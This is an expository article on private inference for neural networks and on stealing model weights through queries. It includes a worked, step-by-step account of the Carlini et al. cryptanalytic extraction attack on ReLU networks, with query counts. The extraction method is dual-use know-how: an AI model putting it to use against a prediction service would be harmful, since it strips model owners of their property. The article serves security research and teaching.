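# Stealing a neural network through private inference: breaking the protocol versus asking ordinary queries

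## What private inference promises to hide, and from whom

Private inference is a family of cryptographic methods for running a neural network when one party owns the network, another owns the data, and neither wants to share what it has. The network's owner is typically a company with a server, and the data's owner is one of its clients. They compute a prediction together, and the client learns the result. The company learns nothing about the client's data, and the network's weights (the numbers produced by training) never leave the server in readable form.

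*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), which describes a system that many later protocols build on, gives the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal images. If the hospital published the network, it could no longer charge for it, and the network may reveal facts about the patients whose records it was trained on. If the hospital instead ran an ordinary web service, users would have to upload their scans, which the hospital might prefer not to hold because it would be liable if they leaked. Private inference is meant to let users run the network on their scans without the hospital revealing the network or seeing the scans.

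A client of such a service may still try to copy the network. It can follow the protocol, collect predictions and reconstruct the network from them, or it can break the protocol by sending false values during the computation and studying the responses. How much more it learns by breaking the protocol depends on what the cryptography guarantees, which is easy to overestimate.

### The network, and what the client already knows about it

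Much of the work on private inference, and on copying networks through their predictions, deals with ReLU networks. These alternate two kinds of layer. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A and adds a list of constants b. A non-linear layer then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) to each number separately: negative numbers become zero and the rest pass through unchanged. With two linear layers the whole network is

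f(x) = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. Each row of A₁, with its constant and its ReLU, makes up one neuron. Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture, but these fit the same description, because one can always write a convolution as a matrix product. ReLU is straight on either side of zero and has a single kink there, so a network built from it is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is an ordinary linear function.

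The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A service may return all the logits or only the name of the highest-scoring class, called a hard label.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, separate a network's architecture (the number of layers, their dimensions and any constraints on the weights) from its parameters (the actual values in the matrices and constants). Private inference protects the parameters, but the architecture is usually public. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *EncFormer* (2026), a protocol for the Transformer networks behind language models, both assume that the two sides know it. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) lets both sides know more, including the type and dimensions of each layer, the size of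 the number field the protocol uses, and even the mean and standard deviation of the training set.

Gazelle hides more of a network's architecture than most private inference protocols. It reveals the number of layers and the size of each, but hides the filter sizes and which layers are convolutions. The server can also obscure the layer count and sizes by adding dummy layers and neurons, though this adds overhead. Still, an attacker trying to copy a model generally knows its architecture from the start, and the extraction attack of Carlini and colleagues assumes this knowledge.

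### One prediction, layer by layer

The protocols that matter most here are hybrids, which use one cryptographic tool for linear layers and another for ReLU. Homomorphic encryption suits linear layers because it lets the server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by its own numbers without the key. It is awkward for ReLU, which involves a comparison, so Gazelle uses a garbled circuit there. One party scrambles a circuit of logic gates, and the other evaluates it gate by gate without learning the values on the wires. Juvekar and colleagues chose this split by counting operations. The work in a linear layer grows with the square of the input size, so its circuit would be very large, while the circuit for ReLU grows only in proportion to the input.

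Additive secret sharing joins the two tools. To share a number v, a party draws a random r from the integers modulo some p, keeps r, and gives the other party v − r. Either part alone is uniformly random and carries no information about v. Adding the two parts modulo p recovers v.

A toy network does all its arithmetic modulo 101, with numbers above 50 standing for negatives. Its first layer has a single neuron with weights 3 and −2 and constant 1. For the client's input (5, 4), the neuron's value before ReLU is 15 − 8 + 1 = 8.

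1. The client encrypts 5 and 4 under its own key and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes an encryption of 8, without seeing the 5, the 4 or the 8. It draws a random mask, say 60, subtracts it under the encryption and returns the result. The client decrypts 8 − 60, which is 49 modulo 101. The client now holds 49 and the server holds 60.
3. Both parties feed their shares into the garbled circuit. The circuit adds them to get 8, checks whether the number is positive, keeps it because it is, and subtracts a fresh mask that the server has chosen, say 70. The client gets 39 and the server keeps 70.
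4. The client encrypts 39 and sends it. The server adds its 70 under the encryption and has an encryption of 8, ready for the next linear layer.

The loop repeats until the last linear layer, which has no ReLU after it. The server then sends its share of the output to the client, which adds the two shares to get the prediction.

Real systems differ in detail. Gazelle's numbers are about 20 bits long, and its server adds the first mask where this example subtracts it. *OptiPrime* (2026) keeps the encrypted linear layer and the random mask but hands the shares to a different joint protocol for ReLU. In 2020 Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, in *Delphi*, rearranged the work so that the slow encryption happens before the client has an input at all. Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *DELPHI*, the conference slides for the same system, set out the exchange for a layer with matrix L. In advance,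 the client picks a random r and sends it encrypted; the server picks a random s and returns an encryption of Lr + s, which the client decrypts and stores as y. When the real input x arrives, the client sends x + r in the clear. The server computes

z = L(x + r) + s = Lx + y

on ordinary numbers, on a graphics processor if it likes. The server's z and the client's y now differ by exactly Lx, so the two are again in possession of shares. The garbled circuit takes both and outputs ReLU(z − y) + r₂, which is the next layer's input under the next mask. This and some changes to the networks themselves made Delphi up to 22 times faster than Gazelle and cut communication about ninefold.

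In their talk on *Muse*, a 2021 protocol built to withstand cheating clients, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues list six systems that follow this pattern: CrypTFlow2, Delphi, Gazelle, SecureML, MiniONN and EzPC. In all of them, the two parties hold shares of every layer's output, and the client takes part in every layer. Attacks on these protocols use the client's ability to change its share undetected. In the toy example, the client can encrypt 44 instead of the 39 it received, so that the next layer runs on 13 instead of 8, and the server cannot tell.

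### Protocols with no exchange between layers

Other designs keep the client out of the middle of the computation. With fully homomorphic encryption, which supports arbitrary functions of encrypted data, the client encrypts its input once, the server evaluates the entire network on the ciphertext, and the client decrypts one result. This takes a lot of computation. CryptoNets, an early system of this kind, had to replace ReLU with squaring and retrain the network. Juvekar and colleagues found that it still took 297.5 seconds to classify a handwritten digit, while Gazelle took 30 milliseconds. Those figures are from 2018 and the encryption has improved a good deal since, but *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) still describes modern networks as computationally demanding to run entirely this way. Developers have not settled on one approach. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving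 Transformer Inference* (2026) offers its speed-ups in two versions, one for fully homomorphic protocols and one for hybrids that pass along secret shares.

One can also put the whole network into a single garbled circuit, as *XONN* (2019) does. It keeps the circuit manageable by using binary networks, whose weights take only two values. The intermediate values exist only as scrambled labels on the circuit's wires, and the client has no layer-by-layer share to replace. Known techniques can also upgrade such a protocol to resist parties that cheat, which *XONN* presents as an advantage of the design.

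Hybrid protocols are fast because the client helps compute every layer, but this also exposes them to a client that tampers with the computation.

### The ideal-world test

Cryptographers define security by comparing two worlds, and Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the standard account of how the comparison works. They do not require that the client learn nothing about the weights, because the prediction depends on the weights and no useful protocol could meet that requirement.

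In the ideal world there is an incorruptible third party. The client gives it the input x, the server gives it the weights W, and it hands the client the prediction M(x) and hands the server nothing. Nobody exchanges any other message, so nothing except the prediction can leak. A real protocol is secure if taking part in it is no more informative than that. To make this exact, let the client's view be everything it has at the end of a run: its input, its own random choices and every message it received. The protocol is secure against the client if there is an efficient program, the simulator, which knows only x and M(x) and yet produces a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one:

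Sim(x, M(x)) ≈ view(x, W), for every x and W.

The sign ≈ means that any difference in probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. A matching condition, in which the simulator knows only W, protects the client from the server.

Under this definition, if the client could work out a weight from its view, it could also run the simulator on x and M(x), apply the same procedure to the fake view, and get the same weight. Anything the client learns about the weights therefore comes from the prediction.

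The toy protocol passes. The simulator can replace the 49 and the 39 with any random numbers between 0 and 100, because the server's masks make the real ones uniformly random too. It needs the prediction only at the end, when it sets the server's final share to M(x) minus the client's share so that the two shares add up to the prediction. The client holds the decryption key, so a processed ciphertext must also not carry traces of the matrix used to process it. Juvekar and colleagues therefore require function privacy, which means that even someone with the key learns only the message from the ciphertext and nothing else about the computation. The proof in *EncFormer* works the same way as the toy proof on a larger scale, replacing every block's real transcript with a simulated one, one block at a time.

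All of this assumes that the client follows the protocol. A party that follows every step but studies whatever it receives is called semi-honest, as is a protocol with guarantees only against such parties. Lindell calls this a very weak model of an adversary. It doesn't cover even a party whose only deviation is to pick its "random" numbers in a non-random way, which is enough to break some natural protocols completely. A semi-honest protocol still prevents accidental leaks between parties that basically trust each other, and designers often start with one and strengthen it.

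*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) argues that the clients of a prediction service should not be trusted to follow the protocol, because there are many of them and their incentives vary. The server is easier to trust because, as Xu and colleagues put the argument, it is usually one fixed machine maintained by an organisation with a reputation to protect. This difference motivates client-malicious security, a guarantee that holds even if a client deviates from the protocol in any way, provided the server follows it.

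The ideal-world test has to change for this case because a deviating client can ignore the x it was supposed to use and send whatever it wants. The simulator therefore receives no x. It has to respond to the client's messages as they arrive, extract from them the input x′ that the client has in effect used, pass x′ to the trusted party, and build a view consistent with the answer M(x′). If it can do this for every cheating strategy, then cheating yields one prediction on one input of the client's choice, which an honest client could also get by entering x′.

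Client-malicious security restricts even a cheating client to black-box querying, in which the client chooses inputs freely and sees only the official outputs. This is the most such a protocol can achieve, and it doesn't limit what a client can work out from those outputs. Carlini and colleagues accordingly put secure inference in the same class as a public prediction interface, since both return outputs for whatever inputs the client chooses.

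Many current protocols promise even less. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to ensure that the client learns nothing about the parameters beyond the inference outputs, and proves this for semi-honest parties. *EncFormer* also assumes semi-honest parties.

### What the definition leaves out

The simulator is given the prediction, so the guarantee does not cover anything that can be inferred from predictions, however sensitive it may be. Delphi acknowledges this in a passage quoted by Carlini and colleagues, which says that secure inference does "not hide information" about the function "that is revealed by the result of the prediction".

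A network with no ReLU, f(x) = a · x + b with d inputs, shows how much that can allow a client to learn. The client asks for the prediction at zero and gets b. It then sets one input at a time to 1 and the others to 0, and each answer minus b is one entry of a. After d + 1 queries it has every weight, even though it has followed the protocol exactly and the protocol has met even the client-malicious definition. Any extra difficulty in copying a real network comes from its non-linear layers, not from the cryptography.

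Protocol designers mostly set aside attacks that use only inference results. *Joint Linear and Nonlinear Computation across Functions* (2022) declines to defend against them and points to differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, as a separate remedy. *XONN* also puts them outside the scope of private inference, though it proposes a simple extra layer at the end of the network to thwart them. Excluding these attacks is a legitimate division of labour but a weaker reason to feel safe. Carlini and colleagues observe that the field has often implicitly assumed that predictions leak little and that rebuilding a network from them would be hard.

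Carlini and colleagues then tested that assumption. Their attack treats the network as a black box, a setting that they say covers secure inference, and it rebuilt a network of about 100,000 parameters from roughly three million predictions. Most other research treats private inference and model stealing separately. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of language-model services and found that each line of research assumes a different adversary: a curious provider in work on cryptographic inference, and a malicious user who attacks the provider in work on model stealing. The two adversaries seldom appear in the same threat model, so it is hard to tell from either literature alone how a private-inference protocol affects a network's secrecy.

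The two attacks can be compared by giving two clients the same semi-honest service and the same number of queries. One client follows the protocol and keeps its predictions, while the other tampers with its shares. The comparison measures how much closer the second client gets to the server's network. If the gap is large, client-malicious security is worth its overhead. If honest predictions are already enough to rebuild the network with little effort, preventing tampering protects little, and it is doubtful whether hiding the weights was worth the overhead.

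## What counts as a copy of a network

Comparing an honest client with one that tampers with the protocol requires a measure of how closely each has copied the server's network. Researchers use several measures, and the same attack can succeed completely by one and fail by another.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts an attacker's possible aims into four types. Let f be the server's network and g the client's copy.

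- Exact extraction: g has the same architecture as f, and every weight is equal.
- Functionally equivalent extraction: g(x) = f(x) for every input x, whatever the weights of g are.
- Fidelity extraction: for inputs x drawn from some chosen distribution D, g and f name the same class as often as possible.
- Task accuracy extraction: g names the correct class at least as often as f does.

The list runs from hardest to easiest. Exact extraction guarantees equivalence, and equivalence guarantees perfect fidelity on every distribution. Perfect fidelity on the task's own data guarantees equal accuracy. None of the reverse implications holds. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on 20% if they make mistakes on different inputs. Fidelity can even conflict with accuracy, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes.

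The client's motive determines which aim matters. A client who wants to avoid paying for the service, or to set up a rival one, needs only accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues call the other motive reconnaissance, where the client studies the copy to attack the original. The client might look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them, or try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. These attacks work better when the copy makes the same mistakes as the original.

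Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a private inference protocol leaks. A client with enough data of its own could train an equally accurate network without querying the server, and would learn nothing about the server's weights.

### Equivalence with a tolerance

Computers round their numbers, and nobody can test every input, so Carlini and colleagues relax functional equivalence with two tolerances. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

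Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. Carlini and colleagues take S to be all inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Their copy of a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output stays within about 10⁻⁸ of the original on all but a billionth of S. Allowing no exceptions (δ = 0) raises ε only to about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

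In principle, a copy can miss important behavior even when δ is tiny. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with 3k hidden neurons that output a nonzero value on at most a fraction p⁻ᵏ of inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network with twelve hidden neurons can be nonzero on as few as one input in 4.3 billion. A "copy" that always outputs zero would then be (0, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to the original but miss all of its nonzero outputs. Finding the inputs that produce them takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case. Even with both sets of weights, checking that two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that works in general. These networks are contrived, but they show why any efficient attack that guarantees equivalence has to rely on assumptions about its target.

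The definition also needs adjusting for services that return only hard labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, consider networks with a single output, where the label is 1 if f(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Doubling f changes no label, so they count g as equivalent if g(x) = c · f(x) for one fixed constant c > 0. The version with tolerances is

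Pr[ |g(x) − c · f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for some fixed c > 0.

### Why outputs never settle the weights

A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron is small enough to work through by hand and will serve as the running example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) + 1.

At (1, 1) the neuron's value before ReLU is 5, and the output is 3 · 5 + 1 = 16. Now halve everything inside the ReLU and double the weight outside:

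6 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5) + 1.

At (1, 1) the neuron's value is now 2.5, and the output is 6 · 2.5 + 1 = 16 again. The two formulas agree on every input because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore never changes the network's output. A client cannot tell which of the two networks the server holds, however many queries it sends and however precise the answers are.

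This works only for positive c. Flipping the signs inside the ReLU gives 3 · ReLU(−2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1) + 1, which outputs 1 at (1, 1) instead of 16. An attacker can therefore ignore a neuron's scale but usually has to get its sign right.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary too. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output. Because of these symmetries, Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction "purely a strawman" for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs.

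The symmetries leave very little undetermined, though. The running example has five parameters, and its outputs fix four numbers: the neuron's weights and constant multiplied by 3 (6, 12 and −3), and the final constant (1). Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the same count holds for larger networks. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The network with 128 hidden neurons has about 100,000 parameters, and rescaling leaves only 128 numbers' worth of them undetermined.

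Reordering and rescaling are usually the only freedom, but not always. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks that look unrelated:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The functions are identical even though all three neurons have the opposite sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping a neuron adds or removes a linear term, and here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the change from −6 to −10 cancels. Ramakrishnan proves that in a network with one hidden layer, some arbitrarily small change to the weights always rules out such coincidences, so that only reordering and rescaling neurons leave the function unchanged. In deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar found whole regions of weight settings in which no neuron is superfluous, yet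 the weights can be varied continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

A transformer's weights can vary in more ways than a ReLU network's without changing its output. Its attention layers use a query matrix and a key matrix only through their product, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to cancel the change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among the symmetries of common architectures. If queries and keys have d entries each, it leaves d² numbers undetermined in each attention head, compared with one for each ReLU neuron.

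Hard labels leave further freedom in the last layer. Suppose the last hidden layer produces a list of numbers h and the logits are Ah + b. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive λ and then adding the same amount v · h + β to each, for any vector v and number β, does not change the winning class. For instance, logits of 2, 5 and 1 might become 7, 13 and 5. With 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, this adds 66 undetermined numbers to those that rescaling already hides. If the service returns probabilities instead, they reveal λ but not the common shift.

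Labels can also reveal far less than this count suggests. The running example never outputs less than 1, so its label is always 1 under Chen and colleagues' rule. The constant network g(x) = 1 is not a multiple of the example but gives the same label on every input, so no hard-label attack could distinguish the two.

### What exact weights would add

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) applies the same four goals to private inference. It points out that a client of an ordinary prediction service can achieve functional equivalence at best, while a client that deviates from a hybrid protocol can, in theory, recover the exact weights. The deviating client can shift the values inside the network, which may be 5 in one network and 2.5 in another even when both give the same outputs.

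In practice, an attacker gains little from having the original's exact weights rather than an equivalent copy. Someone with an equivalent copy can run it privately as often as they like, without fees or monitoring by the server. Because the copy computes the same function, its gradients with respect to the input match the original's, and an attacker can use them to construct adversarial examples that are certain to work on the original. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can also inspect the copy's internal representations for sensitive attributes that the network learned by accident. If the copy differs only in the order and scale of its neurons, it has the same internal features as the original.

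The exact weights do matter for further training. Zhao and colleagues review how these symmetries affect learning, and the running example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output at (1, 1) in new data is 15, while both networks give 16. One small step of gradient descent on half the squared error lowers the output in proportion to the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the five parameters. That sum is 5² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² = 53 for the original weights and 2.5² + 6² + 6² + 6² + 1² = 115.25 for the rescaled ones. With the same step size, the second network's output therefore falls more than twice as far. Reproducing the owner's later training runs, or applying an update distributed as a list of weight changes, would require the original scales and order, but someone who only wants to adapt the copy can choose a different step size.

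The server can also remove this advantage by reordering and rescaling its neurons before serving the network, within the limits of its arithmetic. A cheating client would then recover weights that are no more authentic than those of any other equivalent copy. When comparing the two clients, it is reasonable to count an equivalent copy as complete success for either.

### Agreement is much weaker than equivalence

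Copies that only agree with the original on a test set are far more common than equivalent copies, and can be very different from them. If every test input for the running example has both coordinates between 0 and 0.1, the neuron's value before ReLU is never above −0.4 and the output is always 1. A network that always outputs 1 then has a fidelity of 100%, even though its owner knows nothing about the weights 2, 4 and 3.

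Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on the original's answers. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images but on only 59% to 66% of uniformly random inputs. The 66% came from copies that started from the same initial weights as the original and saw the data in the same order.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, measuring agreement and weight recovery side by side. The researchers first recovered as many hidden neurons' signatures as they could. (A signature is a neuron's weight vector up to a nonzero factor, so its sign is still unknown.) They then estimated the signs and constants, and trained the remaining parameters on the original network's labels. The experiments show how loosely agreement is tied to recovery, but not how well a real attack would do, because the code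 read gradients, hidden values and even true weights that no client would have. The table gives five of their eight networks, all with four hidden layers. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

| Network | Signatures recovered | Correct signs among these, averaged over layers | Agreement on ordinary inputs | Agreement on unusual inputs |
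|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest synthetic, ReLU | 20 of 32 | 60% | 99.3% | 21.7% |
| Largest synthetic, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 43.4% |
| Largest synthetic, Leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 53% | 56.4% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 54% | 58.3% | 33.8% |

Half of the unusual inputs are drawn uniformly from the box that the data occupies, and the other half come from a bell curve three times as wide as the data.

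The copy of the largest synthetic ReLU network agrees with the original on every ordinary input, even though the procedure recovered barely half of the signatures, none of them in the deepest hidden layer, and got about half of the signs wrong. The procedure recovered 97% of the signatures of the Leaky ReLU network for photographs, but that copy disagrees with the original on four inputs in ten.

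The perfect fidelity scores on the synthetic data are weak evidence of a copied network. The data consists of clusters that the larger original networks classify without error, so any other classifier that makes no errors will agree with them completely, whatever its weights. Fidelity then measures only accuracy. A baseline trained on labels alone also reached 100% on the largest synthetic networks. In a step-by-step test on the largest ReLU network, agreement was 14% after the constants had been estimated and rose to 100% once the last layer had been fitted to the labels, before any search for better signs. A flexible last layer can evidently reach full agreement using hidden features that are quite different from the original's.

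Wrong signs can also leave most labels unchanged. Flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron whose value before ReLU is z changes its output by |z|. If the later layers magnify a change by at most a factor L, no logit moves by more than L|z|, and the label stays the same whenever the top logit leads by more than 2L|z|. In another experiment, Biswas and colleagues stopped their sign-finding procedure from reading the original's weights. Only 46% of its decisions were then correct, slightly worse than chance, yet the copies matched the originals' labels on 99.7% of inputs on average.

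Showing that a copy has the original's weights requires matching up the neurons, allowing for rescaling and comparing the weights directly. A researcher who owns both networks can do this, but a client cannot. The client can try inputs far from the ordinary data, which would have exposed every copy in the table. Biswas and colleagues caution, however, that even high agreement on such inputs would not prove that the weights match.

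## What numerical outputs reveal to an honest client

A client that follows the protocol receives only a prediction from each run. If the predictions are numbers, such as risk scores or logits, the client can collect several and work backwards to the model. This takes very little effort for a linear model, as Narasimhan (2026) shows with a medical example in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*. A diagnostic lab owns a formula for a risk score, a weighted sum of four biomarkers plus a constant. A hospital encrypts a patient's biomarkers, the lab applies its formula to the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the score without seeing the formula.

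A client can recover all the weights of a linear model with d inputs in d + 1 queries. The hospital therefore needs five invented patients, one with every biomarker at zero and four that each have a different biomarker at 1 and the rest at zero. Narasimhan ran this attack and recovered the constant and all four weights to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, which is as precise as the encryption scheme allows.

Narasimhan lists four defences the lab could add: noise on the scores, a cap on the number of queries, a decryption key split so that other parties must approve each result, and a non-linear score. A cap would have to be lower than five to leave any of the weights undetermined. Splitting the key does not help if the key-holders routinely approve queries. Narasimhan expects a non-linear score only to make extraction harder, and some non-linear scores don't do even that. If the lab passes its weighted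 sum s through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the hospital can compute ln(p/(1 − p)) to recover s, and the same five queries suffice. A non-linear step hinders extraction only if the client cannot undo it from the output, as with the hidden layers of a ReLU network.

### Reading weights from changes of slope

Carlini and colleagues designed their 2020 attack for these hidden layers. They took the idea from differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing the outputs for pairs of slightly different inputs. A ReLU network's slope is constant within each linear region and changes only at a critical point, an input at which some neuron's value before ReLU is zero. The neuron contributes to the output on only one side of that point, so the change in slope depends on that neuron's weights alone.

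The running example is f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) + 1. Suppose the client knows that the network has two inputs and one hidden neuron but doesn't know any of its five parameters.

1. **Find a critical point.** The client queries inputs along a line, say those of the form (t, t). It gets 1 at t = 0, 7 at t = 0.5 and 16 at t = 1. On a straight line the middle value would be 8.5, so there is a kink somewhere. Further queries close to the two ends give slopes of 0 and 18. The lines y = 1 and y = 18t − 2 meet at t = 1/6, and a query there returns 1, as both lines predict. The critical point is (1/6, 1/6). If the prediction had failed, there would have been more than one kink, and the client would have halved the interval and tried again.
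2. **Read the ratio of the weights.** From the critical point, the client moves x₁ by 0.01 in each direction and gets 1.06 and 1. The slope is 6 on one side and 0 on the other, a change of 6. For x₂ the change is 12. These are the products 3 · 2 and 3 · 4, and the client cannot separate the factors. Dividing one by the other removes the 3 and leaves the ratio 1:2, which is the neuron's signature. The neuron's value is zero at the critical point, so x₁ + 2x₂ + c = 0 there, and c is −0.5.
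3. **Find the sign.** ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5) have their kink in the same place. The client raises x₁ by 0.1 and gets 1.6, then lowers it by 0.1 and gets 1. ReLU blocks the second move, so the neuron is active on the upper side and the first version is right.
4. **Remove the layer.** The client can now compute h = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5) by itself, and the rest of the network is linear in h. The output is 1 when h is 0, and 16 at (1, 1), where h is 2.5. The outgoing weight is therefore 15/2.5 = 6.

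The client recovers 6 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5) + 1, the same rescaled network that no client can tell apart from the original. It has not learned the weights 2, 4 and 3, and doesn't need them. The attack takes about a dozen queries.

With more neurons in the layer, step 2 still works because of a cancellation. Let x\* be a critical point of one neuron, wᵢ its weight on input i, v the weight from the neuron to the output, and eᵢ a step of length 1 along input i. Then for a small enough ε,

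[f(x\* + εeᵢ) + f(x\* − εeᵢ) − 2f(x\*)] / ε = v · |wᵢ|.

Every other neuron is linear near x\*, so its changes in opposite directions cancel. The formula gives only the size of each weight, but the client can move two inputs at once to check whether their weights have the same sign. In the example this gives 18, the sum of 6 and 12, so the signs match. If the weights had been 2 and −4, it would have given 6, the difference.

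Step 3 becomes harder because the other neurons make the output slope on both sides of the kink. The client has to find a change to the input that alters the target neuron's value without changing the others in the layer. It can calculate such a change from the signatures if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. In a wider layer, there may be no such change.

### Going deeper

For a network with several hidden layers, the client treats each layer it has copied as known preprocessing and attacks the next one. A search along a line finds critical points from every layer but doesn't show which layer each comes from. Carlini and colleagues first treat them all as if they belonged to the layer under attack. A neuron in that layer gives the same weight ratios at each of its critical points. For a neuron in a later layer, the ratios vary from point to point because they depend on which of the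 neurons before it are active. The client keeps the ratio vectors that repeat and discards the others.

For a deeper layer, the client can no longer nudge one coordinate at a time, because the layer's inputs are hidden values. Instead, it nudges the network's input in many random directions, calculates how each nudge changes the hidden values, and solves a system of linear equations for the weights. On average, half of the previous layer's neurons are inactive at any given input, and the client can't recover the weights attached to them from that input, so it has to combine several critical points of the same neuron. If one yields (1, 2, ?) and another (?, 6, 9), dividing the second by 3 makes them agree on the middle entry, and the full signature is (1, 2, 3).

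For layers too wide for the sign test, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. This needs few extra queries but a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. A computer can check the roughly one million combinations for 20 neurons, but not the 2²⁵⁶ combinations for 256 neurons.

Rounding errors also accumulate. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third unrecoverable. The client can correct this by using the rough copy of a layer to predict where its critical points should be, searching for the true ones nearby, and solving for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

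These were the results in 2020. Each network's name lists the number of inputs, the width of each hidden layer and the number of outputs. The last column is an upper bound on the copy's error over all the inputs considered.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,966,000 | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
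| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 334 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The attack on the largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of this size, but the output of its copy could be wrong by as much as 34. An attack by Rolnick and Körding needed about four million queries for the network with 210 parameters and failed ten times in a row on the one with 420.

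The large networks in the table have a single hidden layer, and the deeper ones are tiny. The 2020 results therefore did not show whether the method would work on a network that was both wide and deep.

### Signs, then signatures

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, replaced the exponential search for signs, which had looked like the main obstacle, with a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point, the client picks a small change to the input that shifts the target neuron's value by Δ and each of the other d − 1 neurons in the layer by only about Δ/√d. ReLU passes the large shift on the active side and blocks it on the inactive side, so the output usually changes more on the active side. A single comparison can mislead because the small shifts in the other neurons also add up, so the client repeats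 it at many critical points and takes a vote.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported recovering a network with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the experiment assumed the signatures were already known and recovered only the signs. When Foerster and colleagues later ran both stages, they could not get past the third layer because signature recovery, which everyone had taken to be solved, failed. They also found neurons for which the vote stayed close to a tie however many critical points they added.

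Liu and colleagues traced the failures in deeper layers to two causes. Sometimes the linear equations for a signature contain too little independent information, so solving them gives a wrong vector. In other cases, a neuron in a later layer produces repeating vectors by chance and is mistaken for one in the layer under attack. They found ways to collect more independent equations and filter out the misidentified neurons, and they combined two fast sign tests to avoid relying on the near-ties. This produced the first attack to recover a deep network from queries alone in polynomial time.

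They extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. They recovered almost all of the weights, and the copy's output is within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. This is a big advance in depth, but the networks are very narrow. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and about 25,000 parameters, only about 500 of them between hidden layers. The copy is also much less exact than those of 2020, since its error may be larger on the remaining 27% of inputs.

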